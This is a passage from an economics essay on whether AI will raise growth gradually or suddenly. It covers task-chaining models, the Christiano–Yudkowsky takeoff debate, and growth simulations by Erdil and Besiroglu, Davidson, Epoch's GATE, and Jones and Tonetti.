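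The experiment supports the first half of Trammell's argument, that people who don't write the code understand it less well. It doesn't show how much longer they would need to debug it, which his example depends on. The time saving was small partly because several engineers spent up to 11 minutes composing requests to the assistant. All of the engineers were also learning something new, whereas an earlier observational study by Anthropic found that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80 percent when people already have the relevant skills.

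A larger study of software development fits the same pattern but doesn't explain it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the study, in which the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang examined more than 100,000 developers. AI tools greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote, but the gains in finished software were much smaller. Unfamiliar code could cause this, but so could review and release procedures that take as long as they did before.

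### Chains

People spend time checking AI output even when they know the work well. If someone has to check every task separately, the checking can take up most of the time the AI saves. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a way to reduce this checking in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. An AI chain is a run of consecutive tasks in which the AI passes its output from one task to the next and a person checks only the final result. For instance, a data scientist might define a question, let an AI do the next three tasks (fetching the data, analysing them and drafting a report), then check only the draft before presenting it.

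In the model, each attempt by the AI at task i succeeds with probability qᵢ, and the person repeats the request until it does. If prompting the AI and checking the result takes t minutes, a single task takes t/q minutes on average. A chain takes

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time for the last task alone. A longer chain fails more often, but it needs no more checking per attempt.

Unreliable AI does less damage here than in Kremer's theory, where a failure ruins the product, because failed work can be retried. If AI performs a chain of 20 tasks with a 95 percent success rate on each, the whole chain succeeds 36 percent of the time. It therefore needs 2.8 attempts on average, each followed by one check, whereas checking every task separately would take about 21 checks. At 99 percent per task, the chain needs only 1.2 attempts.

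This advantage depends on a check that catches every mistake and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains may need more checking, but note that adding a task still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than handling the task separately. Missed mistakes are a more serious problem. A data scientist may approve a well-written report without noticing that the AI fetched the wrong data, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people who delegate the work become worse at finding such errors.

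Chains can also make it worthwhile to have AI do tasks that it does badly. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive tasks. They don't specify a unit of time, so the minutes in the table are an assumption.

| Task | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | AI success rate | Best choice for the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
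| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

The three tasks take 35.4 minutes if the person chooses the best method for each one separately. They take 15.6 minutes if the AI does all three as a chain, even though a person is faster at the first two. The chain needs almost four attempts on average, but the person spends only 4 minutes on each, prompting the AI and checking the third task. If the person did the second task by hand, the chain would be broken and the first task would again take 25 minutes.

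The order of the tasks also matters. In another of their examples, a process has two hard tasks, which take 6 minutes each by hand, and two easy ones, which take 8 minutes each. The AI succeeds at each easy task 70 percent of the time, and each attempt takes 6 minutes of prompting and checking. If hard and easy tasks alternate, AI saves no time and the process takes 28 minutes. If the two easy tasks are consecutive, the AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An earlier version by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples to the AI in one block before class, whereas a tutor does much the same things between exchanges with the student.

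### Thresholds in AI quality

As AI improves, the best arrangement changes at certain thresholds. Demirer and colleagues show this with a hard task that takes 6 minutes by hand and an easy one that takes 8. The AI's general quality, α, ranges from 0 to 1. Its success rate is α on the easy task and α¹¹ on the hard one, so an AI of quality 0.9 succeeds at the easy task 90 percent of the time and at the hard one about 30 percent.

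| AI quality | Best arrangement | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Both tasks by hand | 14 |
| 0.7 | AI does the easy task | 11.7 |
| 0.92 | AI does the easy task | 10.3 |
| 0.95 | AI does both as a chain | 7.4 |
| 1 | AI does both as a chain | 4 |

Improving the AI's quality saves no time below 0.5, and 3.7 minutes in total between 0.5 and about 0.92. Going from there to 1 saves another 6.3 minutes, because a more reliable AI now helps with both tasks and needs fewer attempts at the whole chain. The value is backloaded because most of the gain comes from the last improvements in quality. This differs from the backloading in Amdahl's law because the AI could attempt every task from the start.

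The old and new arrangements take almost equally long at the threshold of 0.92, so total time does not drop suddenly there, but further improvements start to save much more time. Raising quality by 0.01 saves about three seconds just below the threshold and over a minute just above it. Demirer and colleagues compare this with steam power, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them. Different processes will cross their thresholds at different times, so many abrupt changes within firms could add up to fairly smooth growth.

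Over longer periods, firms can also redraw jobs, but that has drawbacks too. In the model, an employer pays for all of a worker's skills all of the time, so a university pays a professor's wage even while the professor wipes the board. The university accepts this because finding someone else in the middle of a lecture would waste more time than it saves. For the same reason, the remaining tasks of two half-automated jobs don't necessarily make one good job. Either one person needs both sets of skills, or two people have to keep handing work to each other. AI can favour broader jobs by reducing the skills a job requires, but it can also favour narrower ones by making handovers easier. Demirer and colleagues make no prediction about which effect will be larger.

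### Where people use AI in practice

To test the chain model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks AI can do, which ones people use it for, and in what order people do them. They started with O*NET, a US database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had already judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. The researchers measured actual use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. Because O*NET doesn't include the order of tasks, they had the language model GPT-5-mini arrange each occupation's tasks in the most plausible sequence.

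An invented order is an obvious weakness, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a catalogue of business processes such as procurement and order management. It contains 13,482 activities in 525 groups, and the practitioners who compiled it listed the activities in the order people carry them out. But the researchers had to match these activities to O*NET tasks by similarity of wording, which is also a weakness. Only 4 percent of the activities were marked as done with AI, compared with 13 percent of tasks in O*NET.

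The first test was whether the tasks people do with AI come in unbroken runs, as they should if people use chains. In both datasets, such runs were far more common than chance would produce. This could simply be because neighbouring tasks are similar, so an AI that can do one can do the next. The second test therefore compared similar tasks in different workflows. People were more likely to use AI for a task when they also used it for the tasks on either side, which fits the prediction that people may add a task to a chain because of its neighbours.

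The third test compared workflows in which AI could speed up the same share of tasks. People did a smaller share of the work with AI when those tasks were more scattered. This result is the most relevant to growth forecasts, because a forecast that only counts the tasks AI can do would treat scattered and clustered workflows alike.

All three tests measure where people use AI, not how much time it saves them or whether output jumps when a chain becomes possible. The conversations with Claude also don't show whether someone checked the intermediate results, which would distinguish a chain from a series of individually checked tasks. In the O*NET data, AI could speed up 44 percent of tasks, but people used it for only 13 percent. This gap may exist partly because the tasks AI can do are scattered, and partly because workers and firms have not yet tried AI on some of them.

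## The case for visible growth before takeoff

Firms can start using an AI before it can do everything, as long as the benefits exceed the cost of adopting it. Christiano's argument about profit in a 2018 essay implies that they will, because whoever built an AI six months before the most powerful one, at half the cost, would earn "6 months of absurd profits". He and Yudkowsky later argued over this line.

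A rough calculation suggests that the cheaper AI would still be well worth building, even though, as defenders of backloaded value can reply, the tasks it can't do will limit its profits. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power lets AI do the same number of additional tasks, and a thousandfold increase takes it from none of them to all. With half the computing power, the AI can then still do nine tenths of the tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating those tasks multiplies output by 27 if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and by 2.7 if they don't. Both figures are generous because they assume infinitely productive machines. But even the lower one would add 170 percent to annual world output, which is now roughly $100 trillion. An AI that delivered 1 percent of that gain for six months would create about $850 billion of value, though the developer would keep only part of it.

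However, $850 billion in half a year is less than 2 percent of world output. The argument shows that somebody will build and sell the weaker AI, but not that it will be in use for long enough to double the economy. Christiano expected the time needed to deploy AI to shrink gradually, because AI in 2018 spread slowly, very powerful AI would spread fast, and systems in between should take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky thought most of the delay came from regulators and slow-moving companies, which weaker AI can't get around.

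Yudkowsky also objected that the argument assumes investors know which line of research leads to powerful AI. Many inventions, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile, came from small projects that the larger field had overlooked. If powerful AI comes from a project like that, nobody will have spent half as much on the same idea six months earlier. Christiano replied that such leaps happen in fields that have received little investment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, jumped ahead of its rivals because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI came close to transforming the world, which would leave few cheap ideas untried.

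### People fill the gaps

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gave a more general reason to expect few sudden jumps in AI's impact. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he argued that at every stage people will do whatever AI can't.

Suppose a product needs 20 equally long tasks in fixed proportions. An AI working alone makes nothing until it can do all 20. But if people do the remaining tasks, output per worker rises by 5 percent when AI takes over the first task, has doubled by the tenth, and reaches 20 times its original level by the nineteenth.

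Ngo used the same idea to explain why human culture appeared so abruptly by the standards of evolution. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from. If they had, he argued, they would have developed more gradually.

Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps, but drew the opposite conclusion about growth. He expected businesses to be mostly people plus one thing that AI does, which would allow only slightly new products. Their owners would take the profits and not try anything more ambitious. He said he found it hard to understand why company heads behave this way, but thought that they do.

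Ngo's account fits an AI that does one task in 20 and adds 5 percent to output. It fits less well when AI does ten of the 20, because the owners then double their output without being ambitious. A more serious problem is that filling the gaps AI leaves can take as much time as the AI saves. Trammell's programmer, for example, needs twice as long to debug code that an AI has written, and so gains nothing. Gap-filling makes early growth likely only where people can do the remaining tasks about as well as before.

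Christiano applied similar reasoning to the last step. He argued that just before people leave a process, they will be improving its output modestly rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck. Suppose an AI can do the last task but costs ten times as much as a person. A firm could already run the process without people, but chooses not to. As the AI gets cheaper, the firm switches when the two cost about the same, so output changes little at that point. Growth can still speed up afterwards, because the firm can add machines faster than it could have hired and trained people.

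Yudkowsky answered that this poorly described how cars displaced horses or how AI displaced people in Go. Cars replaced the whole process rather than taking it over task by task, and nobody kept a horse to make a car slightly better. Even so, horses and cars shared the roads for decades, so a technology can replace a whole process and still spread gradually.

### When AI output adds to human output

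*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argued that even if AI progresses slowly, it may have no major effect on the economy until just before it becomes transformative. In a comment on the post, Christiano said he could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars well before then, and he used a simple model to estimate when the doubling test would be met.

This is the model described earlier, in which AI output simply adds to human output. Let people's output be 1 and AI's output be a. Each year people's output grows by a factor h and AI's by a factor g. The first one-year doubling begins when

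g·a + h = 2(a + 1), so a = (2 − h)/(g − 2)

If AI output triples every year and human output is constant, the two are equal when the one-year doubling of total output begins. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so total output has grown 1.98-fold since then. A little growth in human output lifts this above 2, so tripling barely counts as a slow takeoff. Quadrupling counts as a fast one, because total output grows only 1.5-fold in the four years before the doubling, or 1.7-fold if human output grows by 3.1 percent a year. At that rate of human growth, the dividing line is AI growth of about 3.2-fold a year.

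The two cases differ less when compared year by year. When AI output triples, the economy grows by 6, 11, 23 and 52 percent in the four years before the year in which it doubles. When AI output quadruples, it grows by 4, 6, 12 and 36 percent. Faster AI growth shortens the warning by roughly a year, but growth still exceeds 10 percent in each of the two years before the doubling. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that world output would very likely grow by 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe, but that this might come too late to help.

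Christiano believed AI output was already growing more than threefold a year. Company revenue is an imperfect measure of AI output, but *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* (2026) puts revenue growth in 2025 at three- to fourfold for OpenAI and about ninefold for Anthropic. If AI output kept growing at such rates until it approached human output, the additive model would predict a fast takeoff.

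*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that Christiano's odds of a fast takeoff rose from 30 percent in 2018 to about a third in 2022. He put them between 40 and 50 percent in the later comment, written when he thought AI revenue was in the billions of dollars a year. Over the same period he became less worried about an abrupt leap of the kind Yudkowsky expects, which he put below 10 percent. So most of the increase came from cases like the quadrupling economy, which narrowly fails the test but gives some warning.

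He thought the biggest open question was how much AI would earn before it transformed the world. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood of a slow takeoff would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

### What complementarity does to the test

The additive model leaves out complementarity, which Christiano expected to slow takeoff significantly. He called it "massive" at the time of writing, because AI produced almost nothing on its own but was useful to people. In one form of complementarity, an AI that can work independently for only an hour or a day needs people to divide up long projects and put the pieces together. Together they achieve more than the sum of what each could do alone. Christiano gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this form would be enough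 to make takeoff clearly slow.

A small change to the model shows the size of the effect. Treat the work of AI and the work of people as two inputs with σ = 2. This σ applies to AI and people as a whole, not to individual tasks, and it is above 1 because each can produce something without the other. Total output becomes

a + 1 + 2√a

The last term is the gain from working together. When AI alone could produce 1 percent as much as people do, a is 0.01 and √a is 0.1. Total output is then 1.21, so AI adds 21 percent to output instead of 1 percent.

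The table shows the factor by which the economy grows in the four years before the first one-year doubling, with human output growing by 3.1 percent a year. Takeoff is slow if this factor is at least 2.

| Yearly growth in AI output | Output simply adds up | AI and people are complements (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 6-fold | 1.4 | 2.1 |
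| 10-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Complementarity raises the threshold from 3.2-fold to about 6.7-fold growth a year. With σ above 2, the results would fall between the two columns.

The two sides look opposed because they are making different comparisons. At σ = 0.3, an AI that can do nine tenths of all tasks infinitely well produces nothing alone, but output rises to 27 times its original level when people are free to concentrate on the other tenth. Christiano is impressed by how much this adds to what the AI could produce alone, while defenders of backloaded value compare it with the far greater output that full automation would give.

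The early rise matters more for the doubling test, because the result does not depend on how much larger the later gains are. The last human tasks may even postpone the one-year doubling by holding down output near the end, which would leave more time for a four-year doubling to come first.

Christiano listed other reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the additive model predicts. AI progress also depends on new computers and large experiments, so doubling research labour would not double progress. Investment in AI has grown very fast from a low base, and that growth will be harder to sustain once investment reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

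Two considerations weakened the case for visible growth before takeoff. First, extra copies of an AI added little value when he wrote, but he expected them eventually to be worth at least as much as extra workers, so the value of AI could grow faster than its computing power. Second, few people work on AI research, so AI might speed up its own development once it could do the work of millions of people, long before it matched the output of billions.

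### Growth when people keep some of the tasks

Formal growth models can show what happens between ordinary growth and full automation. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed about a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as world output at least 30 percent above its highest level in any previous year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

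Some of their arguments assume an AI that can replace workers completely. In one calculation, the economy can invest in AI workers as it now invests in machines, and technology stands still. Labour and capital combine with σ = 1. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. Using one estimate of the computing power of the human brain and 2023 hardware prices, Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a cost of $15,000, which requires an investment share of only 20 percent. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power, the cost is $150,000, and even investing the whole of output would barely be enough at those prices. This is a reason to expect very fast growth after AI can replace people, but says little about the years before.

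In another argument, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that people keep some tasks permanently while the rest become almost free. Output then follows the earlier formula for workers who move, because the economy in the model can shift all its resources to the remaining tasks. Published estimates of σ between capital and labour in the United States run from 0.45 to 0.87, and they use 1/3 as a pessimistic value between tasks. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, output rises 32-fold, which over ten years is average growth of 41 percent a year.

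The result depends heavily on workers being able to move. If they can't, output at σ = 1/3 rises only 3.2-fold, which over ten years is 12 percent a year. The share of tasks left to people also matters. If people keep a quarter of the tasks, output rises eightfold even if workers move, and growth averages 30 percent a year only if the change takes less than eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this combination could prevent explosive growth. They also consider the argument shakier than those that assume full automation, partly because computing power may be too scarce for machines to be close to infinitely productive. They estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

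Erdil and Besiroglu also found that growth is backloaded when tasks are strong complements. If machines take over the same share of tasks every year, growth starts slowly and becomes extremely fast at the end. Such an economy can still easily pass the doubling test, so backloading alone doesn't support the sceptics of early growth. Suppose σ = 0.3, workers move to the remaining tasks, and infinitely productive machines take over an equal number of tasks every year until none are left. The first one-year doubling begins when 2.6 years' worth of tasks remain. If automation has been under way for at least four years by then, output has risen 3.8-fold in the last four. In this example, takeoff is fast only if machines go from doing no tasks to doing all of them in less than about 4.2 years.

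When the whole process takes 20 years, automation adds 7.6 percent to output in the first year. If workers can't move, it adds 2.2 percent, which is still large compared with world growth of about 3 percent. In that case, output roughly doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so this case could pass or fail the test. Growth can therefore be visible for years even when value is steeply backloaded across tasks. But real machines would be less productive at first, which would lower the early figures.

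*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* lets the supply of machine work grow over time. It starts from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks, and adds a ceiling on the share of tasks AI can ever automate. There might be a ceiling because the law reserves some work for people, or because customers prefer a human athlete, artist or doorman. Tasks are complements, so the task with the slowest productivity growth eventually sets the whole economy's growth rate.

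| Most tasks AI can ever do | When world output grows by at least 10% a year | Fastest growth in any year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | from 2037 onwards | 85% |
| 99% | from 2037 to 2100 | 81% |
| 90% | from 2038 to 2072 | 60% |
| 80% | from 2038 to 2052 | 44% |
| 60% | from 2038 to 2048 | 23% |
| 40% | from 2044 to 2049 | 12% |
| 20% | never | 6% |

With a ceiling of 90 percent, the bottleneck tasks bring growth back down only after more than three decades. With a ceiling of 60 percent, the economy still grows for a decade at rates unprecedented for the world as a whole. With a ceiling of 20 percent, growth peaks at about twice its present rate, which is weaker support for the view that automating the first few tasks will produce clear signs.

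A variation on the same model has no ceiling but makes some tasks much harder to automate than the rest. Without this hard group, double-digit growth begins five years before full automation. It begins 15 years before if the hardest tenth of tasks needs up to a billion times more computing power, and 41 years before if the hardest half does. In some versions growth peaks before full automation, especially when the hard tasks are few but very hard. This contradicts the simplest backloaded view, in which automating the last tasks must bring the fastest growth. Machines may take over the last few tasks slowly enough to spread out even a very large gain.

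In Davidson's model, larger training runs lead to more automation. The start date of 2037 depends on guesses about how much computing power each task needs, so the dates are much less reliable than the pattern.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, models investment in more detail in *GATE* (2025). In the model, spending on chips, data centres and research increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do more tasks and do more of each. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research. Users can set the strength of complementarity, so the model does not give a single forecast based on one value of σ. They can also add a resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase.

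In *GATE*, investment takes time to have an effect because expanding the stock of chips or factories quickly costs more than expanding it slowly. This smooths out any sudden jump in output. The model can assume either that all displaced workers move to tasks people still do or that they all leave the labour force for good. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, the choice of assumption can make a tenfold difference to output when machines do 90 percent of tasks.

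The baseline version also assumes a single planner who foresees how AI will develop and invests for the benefit of consumers. This planner starts building chips years before AI can do the most valuable tasks. Real investors might hesitate, and *GATE* has an optional setting in which uncertainty about AI lowers investment. Yudkowsky's complaint about overlooked inventions applies fully to the baseline, because its planner overlooks nothing. However, the model leaves out new tasks for people and all technological progress unrelated to AI. Both omissions could make its predicted growth too low.

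### Can 95 percent of the technology have little impact?

All these models let the automated share of tasks rise gradually, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects. He argued that a predecessor with 95 percent of a technology need not have even 10 percent of its impact. Chimpanzees, by his count, have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but they can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no earlier company with 95 percent of Amazon's ideas had a tenth of its value, and no earlier cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's design had a tenth of its transactions.

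The business examples compare one winner with its rivals. A nearly identical online shop can fail because customers prefer the leader, while online shopping as a whole grows steadily. Yudkowsky conceded something close to this when he wrote that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their most important technology. Bitcoin's design was complete when it appeared in 2009, but it needed years to attract many users, so its economic impact was gradual.

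The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to dismiss. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, whereas developers try to make each AI as useful as they can. Ngo's argument also applies, since chimpanzees had nobody to do the parts of a Moon landing that they couldn't. Both answers explain why a nearly human AI should be worth far more than a chimpanzee. But Yudkowsky also concluded from the comparison that a small change in design can add many abilities at once. If AI went from doing a few tasks to nearly all of them within a year, people would have no time to fill the gaps, and the calculations about gradual automation would not apply. His objection is about how fast the automated share can rise, so assuming a different value of σ doesn't answer it.

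Christiano's one testable forecast, made in 2021, was that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which implied at most about $320 million a year after five years. The industry has grown far faster, and Anthropic alone was approaching annual revenue of $45 billion in May 2026. Christiano was right that AI would generate large revenues before it transformed the world, but he greatly underestimated how fast they would grow.

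Yudkowsky's best example of a threshold comes from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each neutron produces k more neutrons on average. If k is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and if k is 1.001, it keeps growing until something stops it. He expects self-improving AI to behave the same way.

The approach to that threshold is visible, however. Below k = 1, each neutron supplied from outside produces a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is the same expression as the limit in Amdahl's law. At k = 0.95, the pile multiplies its supply by 20. Physicists with the right instruments can measure this, although the pile gives almost no power because the supply is so small. The world economy is large, and nobody could overlook AI that even doubled the whole of it. But AI research is a small part of the economy, and AI could speed it up many times over before world output changed much.

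## The case that bottlenecks make growth slow rather than sudden

Electricity, engines and computers let machines take over many tasks, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Some economists infer that AI will raise growth only gradually. They agree with the defenders of backloaded value that the remaining human tasks hold back the rest of the economy, but they expect those tasks to be automated so slowly that even the late gains will take decades to arrive.

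### From Baumol's cost disease to weak links

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who studied the performing arts with William Bowen in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes four players as long as it did in Mozart's day, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where each worker produces more every year. Live music therefore gets more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease, and the sectors that improve slowest make up a growing share of the economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen put this first among his reasons for doubting a fast takeoff.

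The cost disease can slow growth a great deal. Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector where productivity grows by 5 percent a year, and half to one where it doesn't grow at all. Overall growth starts at 2.5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors is 0.3 and workers can move freely, then after 50 years the fast sector receives only 15 percent of spending and overall growth has fallen to 0.8 percent.

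Automation counteracts this by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, growth can stay constant as long as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is 2 percent, σ is 0.3 and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automation raises output by about 2.9 percent a year, whether machines already do a tenth of all tasks or nine tenths. Each newly automated task adds nine times as much to growth at nine tenths as at one tenth, but machines take over only a ninth as many tasks a year. Value can therefore be steeply backloaded across tasks while growth stays constant. Growth explodes in this model only if machines take over all tasks, including research, or the pace of automation rises.

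### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to measure automation's contribution to American growth since 1950. They have revised their numbers several times and warned readers to expect changes. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version on November 23, but the estimates below are from the March 29 version, which uses σ = 0.3.

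Jones and Tonetti measured automation by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, rather than research assistants, review the literature on each industry. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that producers needed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, the human share of tasks in private business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2 percent.

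The next step was to explain total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't account for. In private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. In the model, its growth equals

baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at the tasks they do, plus all other sources of productivity growth. Nobody observes it directly, but Jones and Tonetti calculate an upper limit. Their measure of labour's productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year. That leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent at most. Since capital earned 35 percent of income on average, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce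 the observed growth.

A firm automates a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, as in Christiano's account of the last step. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. In this hypothetical economy, the cost disease sets in. Machines keep improving at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks account for less and less spending. Capital's share of income, which was actually 42 percent in 2023, falls almost to zero. Annual productivity growth is at least 1.0 percentage point lower, a loss of 87 percent.

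The loss is smaller in most individual sectors. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 28 percent of productivity growth in agriculture. Freezing it in 1987 would have removed 20 percent in computers, half in retail and software, and 57 percent in motor vehicles. Part of the difference is that the later date leaves less time for the loss to build up. All these estimates assume that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate even though nobody could use them for anything new, which Jones and Tonetti accept may not be true.

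The estimate for private business also depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's labels:

| Assumption | Baseline growth, at most | Machines improve faster than people by at least | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

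A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti reported a wider range, from 45 percent at σ = 0 to 284 percent at σ = 0.75. The higher σ is, the more concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises predicted output. At σ = 0.5, predicted output exceeds actual output, so people must have been getting worse at their tasks, or something else must have been lowering productivity by almost 1 percent a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, which suggests that either σ is lower or ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is too high.

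An error in that pace could undo the result. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, people still did about 36 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 19 percent. Machines then need not have improved noticeably faster than people, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates "the key 'weak link'" in the results in the January version of the paper, and they planned to improve them.

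### Simulating the next decades

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add feedback between automation and ideas. In their model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines become the cheaper choice for more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research.

Two things slow the process. Ideas get harder to find, and once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Productivity in the tasks people still do also rises by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection to fit the low baseline in their historical estimates.

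The simulation uses two sets of numbers. In the business calibration, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the computer calibration, every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. Jones calls this "Moore's Law everywhere" in his slides from May 2026, the source of the most recent figures in the table. The points marked in the slides have no dates, so the years come from the matching points in earlier versions.

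| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business calibration: income above its old trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Business calibration: income above its old trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer calibration: growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer calibration: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The January version used σ = 0.5 and had no computer calibration. The results of the business calibration have changed little since then. In that calibration, four decades of accelerating growth make people 13 to 19 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the March version, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

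In the March version of the computer calibration, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always keep some essential tasks. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent, and growth in the United States has averaged well below that since. The economy has therefore not been following this path, though it might switch to it.

### When growth explodes

The strength of the feedback depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1 percent. They show that it is roughly

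Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate as long as people always have some tasks left, but if it is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one and growth explodes. Φ is close to 1 in the business calibration, which has human improvement of 0.5 percent, an automation rate of 1.7 percent and output growth of 3 percent. It is about 2 in the computer calibration, where the automation rate is 4 percent.

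The exact value of Φ in the March business calibration is 0.95. With population growing by 1 percent a year, growth in income per person would eventually settle at 19 percent. It would settle at 9 percent if Φ were 0.9, and at 49 percent if Φ were 0.98. In the January version, Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded. Because long-run growth is so sensitive to Φ, we can learn little about the distant future from the model.

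Its results for the next few decades are much steadier, because even an explosion starts slowly. For Φ above 1, Jones and Tonetti give a simplified formula for the number of years until income becomes infinite:

1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

This comes to 178 years with the January numbers (Φ = 1.40 and initial growth of 1.4 percent) and 23 years with the March computer calibration. The full simulation of the March calibration gives almost 40 years because it models the remaining bottlenecks in more detail.

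Growth rises throughout, but Jones and Tonetti find that it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. This supports the claim that most of the value comes late, but not that the change would be sudden. In the simplified version of the computer calibration, output grows 2.9-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, which counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. Growth would also have been far above normal for decades by then.

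### Three futures that look alike

For each calibration, Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run cases. In the first, machines eventually do every task, all income goes to the owners of capital, and growth explodes. In the second, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, capital's share of income falls to zero, and growth slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, intermediate case, people always keep some tasks, but the fraction they do shrinks towards zero. Capital's share of income stays near its present level, and growth keeps rising for a very long time.

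These three cases end very differently, but in the business calibration their growth is almost the same for about 75 years. They differ only in what happens to the last few percent of tasks, which machines take a long time to reach. At the past rate of 1.7 percent a year, the human share of tasks would take 108 years to fall from 19 percent to 3 percent. In the simulation it falls to 3 percent sooner because automation speeds up.

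If AI continues the historical pattern, growth figures for the rest of this century will give almost no indication of whether growth will later explode or stagnate. Growth of 2.5 percent, for example, would not be evidence for or against the last tasks staying human. Growth figures could, however, show which calibration is closer to the truth. Growth in the two calibrations differs by about four percentage points by 2030, and in the computer calibration the three cases separate well before 2060.

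In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, Balsinde concludes hopefully that a 75-year delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality and existential risks from AI. Jones is less reassuring about the risks, arguing that weak links may speed up the harms even as they delay the benefits, because damaging a single link can be enough to break the chain. Someone with a powerful AI could do enormous damage by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI had done much for growth.

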